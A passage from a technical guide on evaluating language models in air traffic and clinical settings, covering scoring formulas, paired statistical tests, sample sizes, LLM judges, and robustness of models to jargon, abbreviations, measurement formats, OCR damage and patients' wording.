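In one of the researchers' examples, a model writes flight level 250 instead of 240 and misses 32% of the weight. Its linear score is 0.68, but its geometric score is 10^(−1.6), or about 0.02. In another, a model writes "singapore tower" instead of "singapore ground" and misses only 8% of the weight, so its linear score is 0.92 and its geometric score is about 0.4.

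For a single action, G depends only on L, so both scores rank any two outputs the same way. They can disagree when a tester averages over many actions. For example, one model might lose a tenth of the weight in every instruction, while another gets nine out of ten instructions completely right and the tenth completely wrong. Both have an average linear score of 0.90, but the first has a geometric score of 0.32 and the second 0.90. The geometric score therefore mostly reflects how many instructions a model gets completely right, which is harsh on the first model if it only ever loses the name of the controller's unit.

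The geometric score penalizes a wrong altitude less in a long instruction than in a short one, because the altitude is a smaller share of the total weight, even though the danger to the aircraft is the same.

### What the models scored

Chang and colleagues ran eight models on the instructions in April 2026 without worked examples, and fine-tuned some small models in May. The standard measure in the table, F1, combines the share of extracted details that are right with the share of required details that the model found.

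| Model | F1 | Linear | Geometric | Instructions with everything right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 0.737 | 0.774 | 0.541 | 44.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 0.634 | 0.719 | 0.431 | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 0.647 | 0.667 | 0.338 | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 0.308 | 0.290 | 0.109 | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.700 | 0.746 | 0.515 | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, risk-aware fine-tuning | 0.772 | 0.805 | 0.686 | 58.4% |

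The choice of score can change which model looks better. GPT-4o mini is slightly ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5 on F1 but well behind it on the geometric score.

Chang and colleagues conclude from the gap between F1 and the geometric score that standard scores overstate the models' reliability. The gap alone is weak evidence, because the geometric formula produces low numbers by design. Their comparison with controllers' judgments is more convincing. Controllers rated how well 200 model outputs preserved the instruction's meaning, and their ratings correlated at 0.44 with F1, 0.59 with the linear score and 0.68 with the geometric score. More than half of the improvement over F1 therefore came with the linear score, which is simpler and easier to explain.

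Risk-aware fine-tuning penalises a training error more heavily when it affects a vital detail such as an altitude or a callsign. It raised Qwen3-8B's geometric score more than ordinary fine-tuning did, and also raised F1. However, the risk-aware version went through the training examples three times and the ordinary one twice, so some of its advantage may come from the extra training. Its lead over GPT-5.4 is also less impressive because GPT-5.4 had no examples to learn from. Adding rules and examples to the prompt of another large model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, raised its geometric score from 0.487 to 0.707 without any fine-tuning.

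### How much depends on the scoring choices

The exact weights made little difference in this study. Giving every detail the same weight changed GPT-5.4's geometric score only from 0.541 to 0.530 and left the order of the eight models unchanged. This matters because the weights are arguably a matter of opinion. The 40 controllers rated callsigns above headings when they rated kinds of detail, but when they rated specific errors, a wrong heading averaged 8.2 and a wrong callsign 7.2.

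The choice of required details mattered far more than the exact weights. When the researchers stopped requiring conditions such as "after RIVER", GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.713 and some models with similar scores changed places. The controllers' ratings also varied most on conditions. A tester should therefore spend more time agreeing with experts on what an answer must contain than choosing between weights of 0.4 and 0.5.

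The smoothing constant also determines how severe the penalty is, so a tester who uses this formula should set it before seeing any results. Chang and colleagues report that changing the constant across four orders of magnitude left the scores the same, but their formula contradicts this. With a constant of 0.001, the wrong altitude would score 0.11 instead of 0.02, and with 0.0000001 it would score 0.006.

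Some of the recorded errors were only differences in labelling. GPT-5.4 kept the number in 86 of 93 explicit headings, but models often labelled "turn left heading two eight zero" as one item, where the reference had separate labels for the turn and the heading. The scoring counted such a heading as missing. A fairer program would convert the model's answer and the reference to a common form, such as "heading = 280", and compare the values.

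It helps to publish plain error counts, such as the number of wrong altitudes in 500 instructions, alongside any weighted score. Readers who disagree with the weights can then apply their own.

### Understated danger and the balanced test

On the readbacks, the researchers measured how often a model rated the danger below its true level. GPT-4o mini did this in 45.9% of cases and Qwen-Plus, a commercial model from Alibaba, in 4.9%, although the two models' geometric scores on the instructions were almost identical. The researchers did not run GPT-5.4 on this test.

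A low rate is not enough to make a model useful, because a model that called every readback extreme would never understate anything. Llama-3.1-8B (2024) understated the danger in just 3.1% of cases but chose the right level in only 24.4%. After risk-aware fine-tuning, it chose the right level in 93.6% of cases and understated the danger in 8.0%. (These last two figures add up to more than 100%, which is impossible if both are shares of all cases, as Chang and colleagues define them. They may have calculated the second as a share of the 700 faulty readbacks.)

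As Chang and colleagues acknowledge, their test cannot show how a model would perform on live traffic, because 70% of its readbacks contain an error. Suppose a model flags 90% of faulty readbacks and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones. Out of 1,000 test readbacks, it would flag 630 faulty ones and 15 correct ones, so 98% of its alarms would be genuine. If only 1% of live readbacks were faulty, then out of 10,000 it would flag 90 faulty ones and 495 correct ones, and only 15% of its alarms would be genuine. A test with many errors is good for finding out which ones a model misses, but estimating how many false alarms it would raise in use requires a random sample of real traffic.

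### Did the noise make a difference?

Suppose a tester runs 400 cases in a clean and an altered version. The model gets 360 of the clean versions right (90%) and 344 of the altered ones (86%), with the following overlap:

| | Altered version right | Altered version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clean version right | 336 | 24 |
| Clean version wrong | 8 | 32 |

The noise broke 24 correct answers and repaired 8 wrong ones. McNemar's test asks whether chance could easily produce such an uneven split. It leaves out the 368 cases in which both versions got the same mark, since they favour neither version. If the noise made no difference overall, each of the other 32 would be as likely to be a break as a repair, like the toss of a coin. The exact form of the test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare two language models on Yiddish, gives

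p = 2 × P(8 or fewer heads in 32 tosses) ≈ 0.007.

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 7 times in 1,000. A tester who treated 90% and 86% as results from two separate samples would get a p-value of about 0.08 and might conclude that the noise had done no harm. Separate samples can differ because one happens to contain harder cases, which pairing rules out. The tester should also report the size of the drop and its uncertainty, here 4 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 6.7.

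The exact test is safer than the common approximation when the result is close to a threshold. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example from a public leaderboard. Two models from 2024, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, differed by 0.46 percentage points on about 10,000 questions. The approximate test gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact test gave 0.054, so only the approximate result was below the usual threshold of 0.05.

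### How many cases to test

A small test can detect only large differences, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) warned. Let δ be the drop in accuracy that the tester wants to be able to detect, and d the share of cases in which one version is right and the other wrong. For an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 0.05 level, Kotawala's formula for the number of pairs comes to

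N ≈ 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ².

In the example, d is 0.08 and δ is 0.04, which gives about 385 pairs, so 400 was only just enough. With separate samples, the tester would have needed about 1,030 cases for each version. Detecting a 2-point drop with the same d would take about 1,560 pairs, because halving the drop roughly quadruples the number. The tester can estimate d from a small pilot test.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but ten altered copies of one clinical note are correlated. A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of copies per note and r is the correlation between their results. If r is 0.3, 400 cases made from 40 notes provide about as much information as 108 independent cases. The same problem arises when a few people wrote most of the entries. Kotawala found that 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbouring models on one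 leaderboard were too small for the test to resolve reliably, or 6 after allowing for correlation within subjects.

### When a test finds no failures

Suppose a tester checks 300 cases for one dangerous error, such as naming the wrong pump, and finds none. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The result is therefore still just compatible with a 1% rate, which would mean about 100 wrongly named pumps in a month with 10,000 entries.

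The general shortcut is the rule of three. If n cases produce no failures, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends the rule for samples of more than 30 and warns that seeing no events does not prove that a treatment is safe. A limit of 0.1% would require 3,000 cases without a failure. If even one case in 300 fails, the rule no longer applies and the limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

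The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials. If only 60 of the 300 cases came from the night-shift contractors, the limit for their entries is 5%. The rule assumes that the scoring would have caught every failure. If the scoring catches only half, the limits double.

### Repeated runs and weak strata

Many language models can give different answers to the same input. A model that is right in 90% of runs on every case has the same average accuracy as one that is always right on 90% of cases and always wrong on the rest, but the two need different remedies. Running each case several times distinguishes them. If each run had an independent 90% chance of being right, the model would get all five runs of a case right only 59% of the time.

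Running the clean versions twice is also worthwhile. If some answers change between the two identical runs, the noise probably did not cause all 24 breaks in the example above.

Repeated runs are no substitute for more cases, because running 400 entries five times still covers only 400 entries. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula that accounts for the number of answers per question, so a tester can work out whether to spend the budget on extra runs or extra cases.

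When a tester reports each stratum separately, they should look closely at the worst one, but the lowest score in a long list is partly bad luck. If a model is 90% accurate in each of ten strata and the tester samples 50 cases from each, the lowest score will typically be about 83%. Before blaming a site or a group of staff, the tester should draw a new sample from that stratum and check whether accuracy is still low.

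### Consistent answers can be consistently wrong

Some tests check only whether the model gives the same answer to both versions, or in every run. These tests don't need reference answers, but they count a repeated mistake as a success. In the example of 400 pairs, the model got both versions wrong in 32. If its two wrong answers matched in all 32 pairs, its consistency score would be 92%, although it got both versions right in only 84% of pairs.

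*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a mistake self-consistent if the model repeats the same wrong answer in all 15 extra attempts. Operational inputs give models many chances to make such mistakes. For example, a model that misreads "u/s" in a pump log as "ultrasound" may do so every time.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that wrong answers match more often when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. He gave two sizes of Qwen3 (2025) 1,171 mathematics, science and general-knowledge problems, eight times each, with the reasoning mode on and off. With reasoning on, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on one set of 500 mathematics problems, it rose from 38% to 51%. Reasoning also made the models right more often, so this is not a reason to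 switch it off, but it makes checking whether runs agree a less useful way to detect errors.

Althoubi also cites Ding's finding that GPT-4.1 (2025) was wrong 48% of the time on a set of hard science questions even when more than 80% of its answers agreed. That figure is less certain because students submitted the runs without recording the exact model version.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that models that applied medical concepts more consistently were also more prone to a set of known medical mistakes, even after adjusting for their medical knowledge. This held only when comparing different models. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about that concept.

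### Checking a model that acts as judge

A program can compare pump numbers, doses and altitudes exactly, but free text has to be read, and many testers use a second language model to read and judge it. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that did this. In the 13 that reported how often the judge agreed with experts, agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%.

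Simple agreement can mislead when dangerous outputs are rare. If 5% of outputs are dangerous, a judge that passes everything agrees with the experts 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, and would be 0 for this judge. One judge in the review, DeepSeek-V3 (2024), agreed with people in 80% of cases but had a kappa of only 0.59. Another, Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), had a kappa of 0.78 on original medical concepts and 0.24 on altered ones. A tester should therefore check the judge on outputs from both clean and altered inputs.

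*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, checked its judge, Llama 3.3 70B (2024), against human experts. One expert labelled a stratified random sample of 320 responses using the same instructions as the judge, and a second labelled 100 of these without seeing the other labels. On one of the main questions, kappa was 0.52 between the judge and the first expert and 0.54 between the two experts. Without the second expert's labels, the disagreement would have looked like the judge's fault. The similar kappas suggest that the categories themselves were hard to apply, in which case the tester should first improve the instructions.

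The expert labels also make it possible to correct the judge's scores, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. Suppose the labels show that the judge passes 98% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If the model's true accuracy is 90% on clean inputs and 80% on altered ones, the judge will report

clean: 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 92.2%

altered: 0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 86.4%

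A 10-point drop in true accuracy then appears as a drop of about 6 points. The tester can recover the true accuracy by subtracting 0.40 from the reported figure and dividing by 0.58, the difference between the two pass rates.

This works only if the judge passes wrong answers at the same rate for both versions. If the judge also has trouble with shorthand and passes 60% of the wrong answers to altered inputs, the measured score for those inputs will be 90.4%, and the drop will almost disappear. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises testers to check whether a judge's error rates differ between the models they are comparing, and the same check makes sense for clean and altered inputs.

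A judge may also share the blind spots of the model it is scoring, especially if both come from the same developer. If both misread "u/s" as "ultrasound", the judge will pass the mistake. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual agreement figures cannot distinguish accurate judging from shared errors. Of the 49 studies it reviewed, 13 involved no human experts, and none tested whether the judge rated the severity of errors correctly. Giving the judge the experts' reference answer and a clean version of the entry reduces the risk of shared errors, because the judge no longer has to interpret the shorthand itself. Experts should still read a random sample of the outputs that the judge passed, including plenty that contain the most dangerous kinds of detail.

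## Testing on clinical records

A few lines of a clinical note can contain jargon, ambiguous abbreviations, bare numbers and marks from a bad scan, but researchers mostly test these difficulties one at a time.

### Jargon

The test that Keng and Sun published in September 2026 has two parts. In the first, the model is given a term in a sentence from a patient's record and must pick its definition from a list of five. The wrong definitions are close in meaning to the right one. For "aorta", they describe other large blood vessels. In the second part, the model must classify a term as jargon or not. The prompt defines jargon as specialised terminology that a layperson would probably not understand. Half of the terms are jargon.

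Keng and Sun compared the general version of Llama-3.1-8B (2024) with UltraMedical, the medically fine-tuned version mentioned in the first section.

| Task | Questions | Score from guessing | General model | UltraMedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the definition | 1,495 | 20% | 76.1% | 74.1% |
| Identifying jargon | 2,990 | 50% | 58.8% | 53.1% |

The gap on definitions could easily be due to chance. It shrank to 0.3 percentage points when the researchers removed the line telling the models to act as a clinical assistant. The gap on identification is more reliable. The general model stayed ahead under every rewording of the prompt, and McNemar's test gave a p-value below 0.001.

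The two models labelled 565 terms differently. UltraMedical alone labelled 563 of these as jargon, and it was right about only 196 of them. It seems to have had a lower threshold for jargon, rather than recognizing different terms. For example, it labelled "vaccination" and "elevated" as jargon, while the general model missed "dressings" on a surgical wound and "compression" as a treatment for a vein disease. In a program that explains records to patients, UltraMedical's errors would produce needless explanations, and the general model's would leave some terms unexplained.

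UltraMedical was also overconfident. When it was wrong and the general model was right, its preference for the wrong answer corresponded on average to about 95% confidence. When the general model was wrong and UltraMedical was right, the general model's confidence was about 84%. A hospital that sent only low-confidence answers to a person for checking would therefore catch fewer of UltraMedical's mistakes than of the general model's.

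Some of those mistakes are debatable, though. All the terms came from a collection in which experts had marked words that would be too hard for someone with at most a seventh-grade education. Keng and Sun then used a program to reclassify about a quarter of them, including "addiction" and "tablet", as ordinary because their medical definitions resembled everyday dictionary definitions. So an expert had thought some patients would not understand even the "ordinary" terms in the test. This may also help explain why both models scored so close to guessing.

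One pair of small models is enough to refute the assumption that medical fine-tuning always improves a model's grasp of jargon. It does not show that fine-tuning is generally harmful, or even that it caused the difference here, because the result may depend on UltraMedical's training data and method. The researchers tried to train their own comparison model to settle this, but could not get a reliable one. A hospital that is offered a medical model should also run the general model it was built from on the same notes and compare the results.

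### Abbreviations

Noticing that "PAC" is an abbreviation is usually easier than working out what it stands for, so a test should score the two steps separately, and each meaning separately too. *Diagnosing our datasets* gives the accuracy of four sizes of Meta's original LLaMA (2023) on two meanings of "PAC", along with an estimate of how often each meaning appears in a body of text.

| Meaning of "PAC" | Estimated count | 7B | 13B | 33B | 65B |
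|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature atrial contraction (an early heartbeat) | 200 | 72% | 84% | 96% | 98% |
| Post-anesthesia care | 25 | 60% | 85% | 85% | 89% |

The largest model still got the rarer meaning wrong 11% of the time, compared with 2% for the common one. The paper picked out these examples because their accuracy differed from what their frequency would predict, so they show the effect of model size better than they show typical accuracy.

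*Medical Abbreviation Disambiguation with Large Language Models*, a 2025 preprint, also found a large difference between models, with GPT-4 (2023) well ahead of LLaMA. Its test set, MeDAL, consists of medical journal abstracts, whose edited, full sentences provide more context than a note such as "72F c/o SOB 2/7, hx MS". A good score on MeDAL is therefore weak evidence that a model can interpret clinical notes. Jafarpour, Cheligeer and colleagues (2025) used clinical notes in *Utilizing Large Language Models to Detect and Decipher Abbreviation in Clinical Notes*. They report better performance at lower cost when they used carefully chosen examples to prepare training data for T5, a much smaller model that Google released in 2019.

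A stress test from August 2026 looked at what abbreviations do to a model's advice. Abdullah, Cambria and Živković (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models*, trained Mistral-7B (2024) to avoid recommendations that would harm a patient, such as dangerous combinations of drugs. They then tested it on 500 invented cases, which they altered in three ways:

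- They reordered the sections, wrote doses in shorthand and left out unimportant context.
- They removed 30% of the laboratory results, other illnesses and other medicines.
- They replaced clear names of drugs and conditions with abbreviations that only the context could settle.

Together, the three alterations reduced the share of answers rated safe from 90.8% to 84.2%. The abbreviations caused the largest loss for every model compared, but the paper gives only the combined figure. The share fell further for a version of Mistral-7B that used retrieval, by 9.4 points from 78.3%, perhaps because misread abbreviations misdirected the search.

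Part of the loss may come from the scoring program rather than the models. The program finds the names of drugs and conditions in an answer and looks them up in a large network of medical facts. If an answer repeats "ASA" from the case, the program could misread it, since it can mean either aspirin or the American Society of Anesthesiologists' classification of a patient's fitness for surgery. That error could make a safe answer look unsafe, or the reverse. A separate rule-based checker and a panel of physicians supported the main results of Abdullah and colleagues, but their figures for the altered cases come from this program alone.

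If the second alteration removes a detail such as the patient's potassium level, the best response may be to ask for it. The scoring did not count abstentions as safe, because the task required a recommendation.

The questions asked about a record can also be ambiguous. Heart registries in the United States employ trained staff, called abstractors, who read patients' records and answer a fixed list of questions about each one. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance on clinical registry* (2026) tested a language model on this task with real records from two institutions. The model's accuracy fell from 96% on the simplest category of question to 62% on the most complex. The human abstractors agreed with one another 98% of the time, so unreliable reference answers can explain little of the fall.

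Average accuracy for these categories hides large differences between questions. In one of the registries, the model's accuracy ranged from 68% to 100% across the 41 questions about whether something was present, and from 12% to 100% across the 22 that required clinical interpretation. A hospital could reasonably let the model answer some of the interpretive questions and not others, but only if the tester reported accuracy on each one.

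### Measurements

Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, tested whether models handle the same measurements equally well in different formats. Their test, ClinicNumRobBench, appeared in April 2026. It has 1,624 questions about the vital signs of 200 patients, taken from a collection of real, anonymised hospital records. (The counts they give for the separate tasks add up to only 1,424.)

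Each patient has between 1 and 50 sets of readings, and the model sees them in one of three forms. An invented set of readings might look like this as structured data:

> {"chart_time": "2180-03-14 14:30", "temperature": 37.2, "heartrate": 104, "resprate": 22, "o2sat": 94, "sbp": 128, "dbp": 74}

A fixed sentence gives every name and unit in full:

> At 14:30 on 14 March 2180, her temperature was 37.2°C, heart rate 104 bpm, respiratory rate 22 breaths/min, oxygen saturation 94% and blood pressure 128/74 mmHg.

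The note-style version puts the same numbers into wording from a real patient note, which could be as terse as this:

> 2180-03-14 14:30 T 37.2, BP 128/74, HR 104, RR 22, sat 94% RA

("RA" means room air, so the patient was not receiving extra oxygen.)

The questions cover four operations. Retrieval means finding one value, such as the heart rate at 14:30. Arithmetic means calculating a value, such as the mean arterial pressure, which is the lower blood pressure plus a third of the difference between the upper and lower pressures (here 74 + 54/3 = 92). Comparison means finding when a reading first crossed a threshold or was at its highest or lowest. Aggregation means counting the sets of readings that meet a condition, such as a rapid heart rate.

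The researchers tested 17 models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of them, first with structured data and then with note-style text.

| Model | Retrieval | Arithmetic | Comparison | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 100 → 98.8 | 97.3 → 93.5 | 86.7 → 72.2 | 78.6 → 62.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini (2025) | 100 → 96.3 | 96.7 → 92.5 | 95.3 → 83.0 | 82.6 → 71.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (2024) | 99.6 → 96.3 | 96.0 → 92.2 | 93.7 → 79.4 | 73.6 → 61.7 |
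| Qwen3-8B with reasoning (2025) | 100 → 87.9 | 97.2 → 94.3 | 94.3 → 77.3 | 76.6 → 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 95.0 → 88.8 | 60.8 → 66.3 | 18.4 → 25.5 | 15.9 → 20.9 |
| UltraMedical (2024) | 89.6 → 66.3 | 66.7 → 42.7 | 27.2 → 18.9 | 31.3 → 15.4 |

GPT-5 found single values almost perfectly in either form, but its counting accuracy fell by 16 points when the readings looked like notes. Scores for fixed sentences were mostly close to those for structured data, so ordinary sentences alone do not seem to be the problem.

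The style of the notes may not explain all of the fall in scores. The note-style texts were also much longer, averaging 1,480 tokens against 551 for the fixed sentences, which gave the model more to search through. The program that built them also made mistakes. The researchers checked 100 of its outputs by hand and found 96 correct. If each output was a single set of readings, a patient with 20 sets would have a 56% chance of at least one fault (1 − 0.96²⁰). Not every fault would change an answer, but faults would most affect comparison and aggregation, where the model has to use many readings at once and where scores fell most.

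The comparison questions may have a flaw as well. With structured data, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-8B with reasoning both got at least 97% of the questions right when asked when a reading first crossed a threshold. Both scored 89.6% on when a reading was highest and 92.7% on when it was lowest. It would be odd for two unrelated models to struggle equally with questions that look no harder. Ties are a likely explanation. If a patient's oxygen saturation reached its high of 100% three times, "when was it highest" has three correct answers, but the test accepts only one. Ties might also partly explain why GPT-5 scored below the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. Testers should ask for the first occurrence or accept any of the tied times.

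#### Abbreviations and missing units

To find out which features of the notes caused errors, Nguyen and colleagues went back to the fixed sentences and changed one feature at a time. They used the aggregation questions and did not include GPT-5. The last column gives the scores on the note-style texts for comparison.

| Model | Full names and units | Abbreviated names | No units | Both changes | Note-style text |
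|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini (2024) | 59.7% | 53.5% | 57.7% | 44.8% | 38.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B (2025) | 43.8% | 33.3% | 39.8% | 30.8% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini (2025) | 82.1% | 80.8% | 81.8% | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning (2025) | 82.6% | 81.1% | 82.1% | 80.6% | 63.2% |
| UltraMedical (2024) | 30.9% | 33.8% | 32.8% | 36.8% | 15.4% |

The researchers conclude that abbreviations and missing units are the main causes of error. They suggest that a name and a unit each help a model connect a number to the right vital sign, so losing both does more harm than losing either one. This explanation fits the results for the two smallest models. For Gemma 3 4B, the two changes account for the whole gap between the fixed sentences and the note-style text. But they account for only about 3 of the 10 points that GPT-4.1-mini lost and 2 of the 19 that Qwen3-8B lost. UltraMedical improved.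 Something else must explain most of the stronger models' loss, perhaps the length of the texts, their varied wording or the faults in how they were built.

This was also an easy test of missing units, because the values made the units clear. "BP 128/74" is almost certainly in millimetres of mercury, and a body temperature of 37.2 must be in Celsius. But a blood glucose of 20 is dangerously high in millimoles per litre and dangerously low in milligrams per decilitre, and hospitals in different countries use different units. A test for a hospital that receives records from abroad should include such values, with "unit not stated" as the reference answer when the unit can't be determined from the record.

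#### The medical models

Nguyen and colleagues compared six medical models with the general models they were built from, and several of the medical models did far worse. With structured data, Microsoft's MediPhi (2025) got 22.0% of the arithmetic questions right, against 75.8% for Phi-3.5-mini. Google's MedGemma 4B (2025) got 1.6% of the comparisons right, against 63.5% for Gemma 3 4B.

Both gaps are hard to interpret. The results list Phi-3.5-mini, but not MediPhi, as running in a reasoning mode, so their scores may not be directly comparable. MedGemma's comparison score is suspiciously low for a model that got 97.5% on retrieval and 71.3% on arithmetic. Comparison was the only operation that required a date and time in a set format. If MedGemma gave the highest heart rate instead of the time it occurred, every such answer would count as wrong. Those errors would be failures to follow instructions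 rather than to handle numbers, and a better prompt might fix them. Reading a few dozen of the wrong answers would show whether this happened.

On structured data, UltraMedical beat Llama-3.1-8B, the general model it is based on, at arithmetic, comparison and aggregation. On note-style text, it was worse at all four operations, scoring 66.3% on retrieval against Llama's 88.8%. A hospital that tested the two models only on database exports would probably have chosen UltraMedical, the weaker model for reading notes.

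### Scanned, faxed and handwritten pages

Many records reach a hospital as images. A fax machine in its standard mode scans only about 98 lines per inch down the page, so a digit in ordinary 10-point type is about ten dots tall. A 3 may differ from an 8 by only a few dots. As with a transcript, the text given to the language model usually doesn't show which characters the OCR program read with low confidence.

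Jung and Choi found that language models could cope with light transcription errors in a spoken question, and they can probably cope with a misspelt word on a scanned page too. Wrong digits are harder to correct, because the surrounding text rarely determines them. Suppose an OCR program reads 99% of digits correctly, and a chart contains 20 blood pressures of five digits each. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole chart is correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In practice, errors tend to cluster on the worst pages, so more than 37% of charts would be free of errors, but the bad ones would contain several each. A model could usually still answer a question about one reading correctly, but a single wrong digit anywhere on the chart could make it misidentify the highest reading.

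OCR programs can also lose a page's layout. If a letter lists current medicines on the left and stopped medicines on the right, a program that reads straight across the page may produce "metoprolol 50 mg warfarin 5 mg". Every character is correct, but the model can no longer tell that the patient has stopped taking warfarin. A line through a drug's name or a tick in a box may disappear. In a chart of vital signs, the numbers may become separated from their headings, which would give the model even less information than the abbreviated names in ClinicNumRobBench do.

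Some language models can read the page image directly. They divide it into small patches, convert each patch into a list of numbers and process these together with the text of the question. This preserves the layout and the crossings-out, and the model can use the rest of the page to interpret a doubtful word. But the software may shrink a large page to fit the model's limits, which can make small print illegible. Because the model is good at producing plausible text, it may also replace an unreadable dose with a common one, where an OCR program might have produced an obvious jumble such as "l?5 rng".

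The fairest way to compare the two methods is to give the same model the same pages in three forms: an exact transcript typed by a person, the OCR text and the image. Suppose the model extracts the right dose from 388 of 400 pages with the transcript, 352 with the OCR text and 368 with the image. The 3% error rate with the transcript is due to the model itself. Using OCR text adds 9 percentage points to that rate, and using the image adds 5. Before choosing the image, the tester should check what kinds of errors remain. If most of the OCR failures are obviously garbled text that a nurse would query, and most of the image failures are believable but wrong doses, a score that weights errors by their consequences could favour OCR.

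Retrieval needs a separate measurement. If an OCR program turns "metoprolol" into "rnetoprolol", a search for the exact word will miss the page, so the language model will not receive it. The tester should record how often the search returns the right page and how often the model answers correctly when given that page. If these figures are 90% and 95%, and the model cannot answer without the page, the system gets about 86% of answers right, and the search causes most of the failures. Switching to a model that reads images would not fix the search failures unless the search also stopped relying on the OCR text.

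A tester can easily make copies of a typed record with real damage by printing it, faxing it to another machine and scanning the result, perhaps twice, since many faxed records are copies of copies. The original file provides the exact text. Handwriting has no such original, so two people who know the field should each transcribe the page from the image alone. They should mark any word they cannot read, and the reference answer to any question that depends on such a word should be "illegible". The handwritten pages should come from many writers.

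## Testing on patients' own messages

Patients describe their symptoms in everyday words, often on a phone and while worried or in pain. Many leave out facts a doctor would ask for. A test on such messages has to show whether a model gives the same advice to people who have the same problem but describe it differently. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Medium is the Message* by rewriting patients' messages in nine ways.

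### Same patient, different wording

The researchers used 61 questions from cancer patients, each with a short medical record written by GPT-4, and 147 health questions from Reddit. These add up to 208, but the paper also gives the total as 225. The researchers excluded conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer so that changing a patient's gender would not change the medical facts.

One of the cancer patients is a 51-year-old woman with melanoma who started two immunotherapy drugs a month ago. These drugs often cause rashes, a few of which become dangerous. She reports a rash and asks whether her treatment is the cause or whether she should worry about something else. Here are parts of her message in four versions:

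| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | I've developed a rash on my arms and legs over the past few days. |
| Uncertain | I think I've developed a rash … Is this perhaps a side effect …? I'm not sure. |
| Dramatic | Oh god, I've developed a rash …! Is this really a side effect …? |
| Typos | I've developed a rash on my arms and legs over the pastV feWw days. |

Llama-3-8B (2024) wrote the uncertain and dramatic versions, and swapped or removed the patient's gender. A simple program made the other five alterations. It inserted or replaced letters at 3% of positions, added spaces or line breaks at 1.5% of positions, turned full stops into exclamation marks, or put the whole text in lower case or capitals.

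The researchers gave every version to GPT-4 (2023), Llama-3-70B and Llama-3-8B (both 2024) and the medical model Palmyra-Med (2023), three times each. Llama-3-8B then labelled each answer for whether it advised the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other clinical resource. The researchers checked these labels by hand.

The models' advice can vary randomly between runs, so the researchers also ran the original messages again. For example, if the advice changed in 10% of cases between two runs of the original and in 17% between the original and an altered copy, they would report a rise of 7 percentage points. The table gives these rises, averaged over the four models.

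| Alteration | Any change in advice about self-management | Newly told to self-manage | Wrongly told to self-manage | No longer told to see a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic wording | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| Uncertain wording | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
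| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

The paper's headline figure, a rise of 7 to 9%, refers to the first column, which counts changes in either direction. Advice to self-manage rose less, by an average of 4.6 points according to the paper, although the nine rows average 3.8.

Typos changed the advice about as often as most other alterations, but the 1.0-point rise in advice to self-manage could easily be due to chance. Most of the extra changes therefore seem to have been towards more care. Lower case did more harm, raising advice to self-manage by 5.2 points. A human reader would hardly notice lower case, but it changes the tokens that the model receives.

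The models wrongly withheld care more often, but their overall accuracy did not change, so they must have wrongly recommended care less often. A tester who reported only accuracy would have missed the problem.

The ranking of the alterations is less certain. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the models' random variation switched off, swapping the gender had the largest effect and dramatic wording had almost none. However, the table for that run lists a 24% rate of change for the unaltered messages, while the text says the rate should be zero. Gourabathina and colleagues claim only that advice changes when the wording does, not that a given alteration reliably pushes it in one direction.

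Some of the alterations may also have changed more than the researchers intended. "Is this really a side effect" expresses a doubt that the original question does not. The printed example of extra spaces contains the word "male" twice, although the patient is a woman. The example with the gender removed still lists her as male. These may be printing errors, but if the models received the same text, the results for those two alterations are unreliable.

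### Differences between women and men

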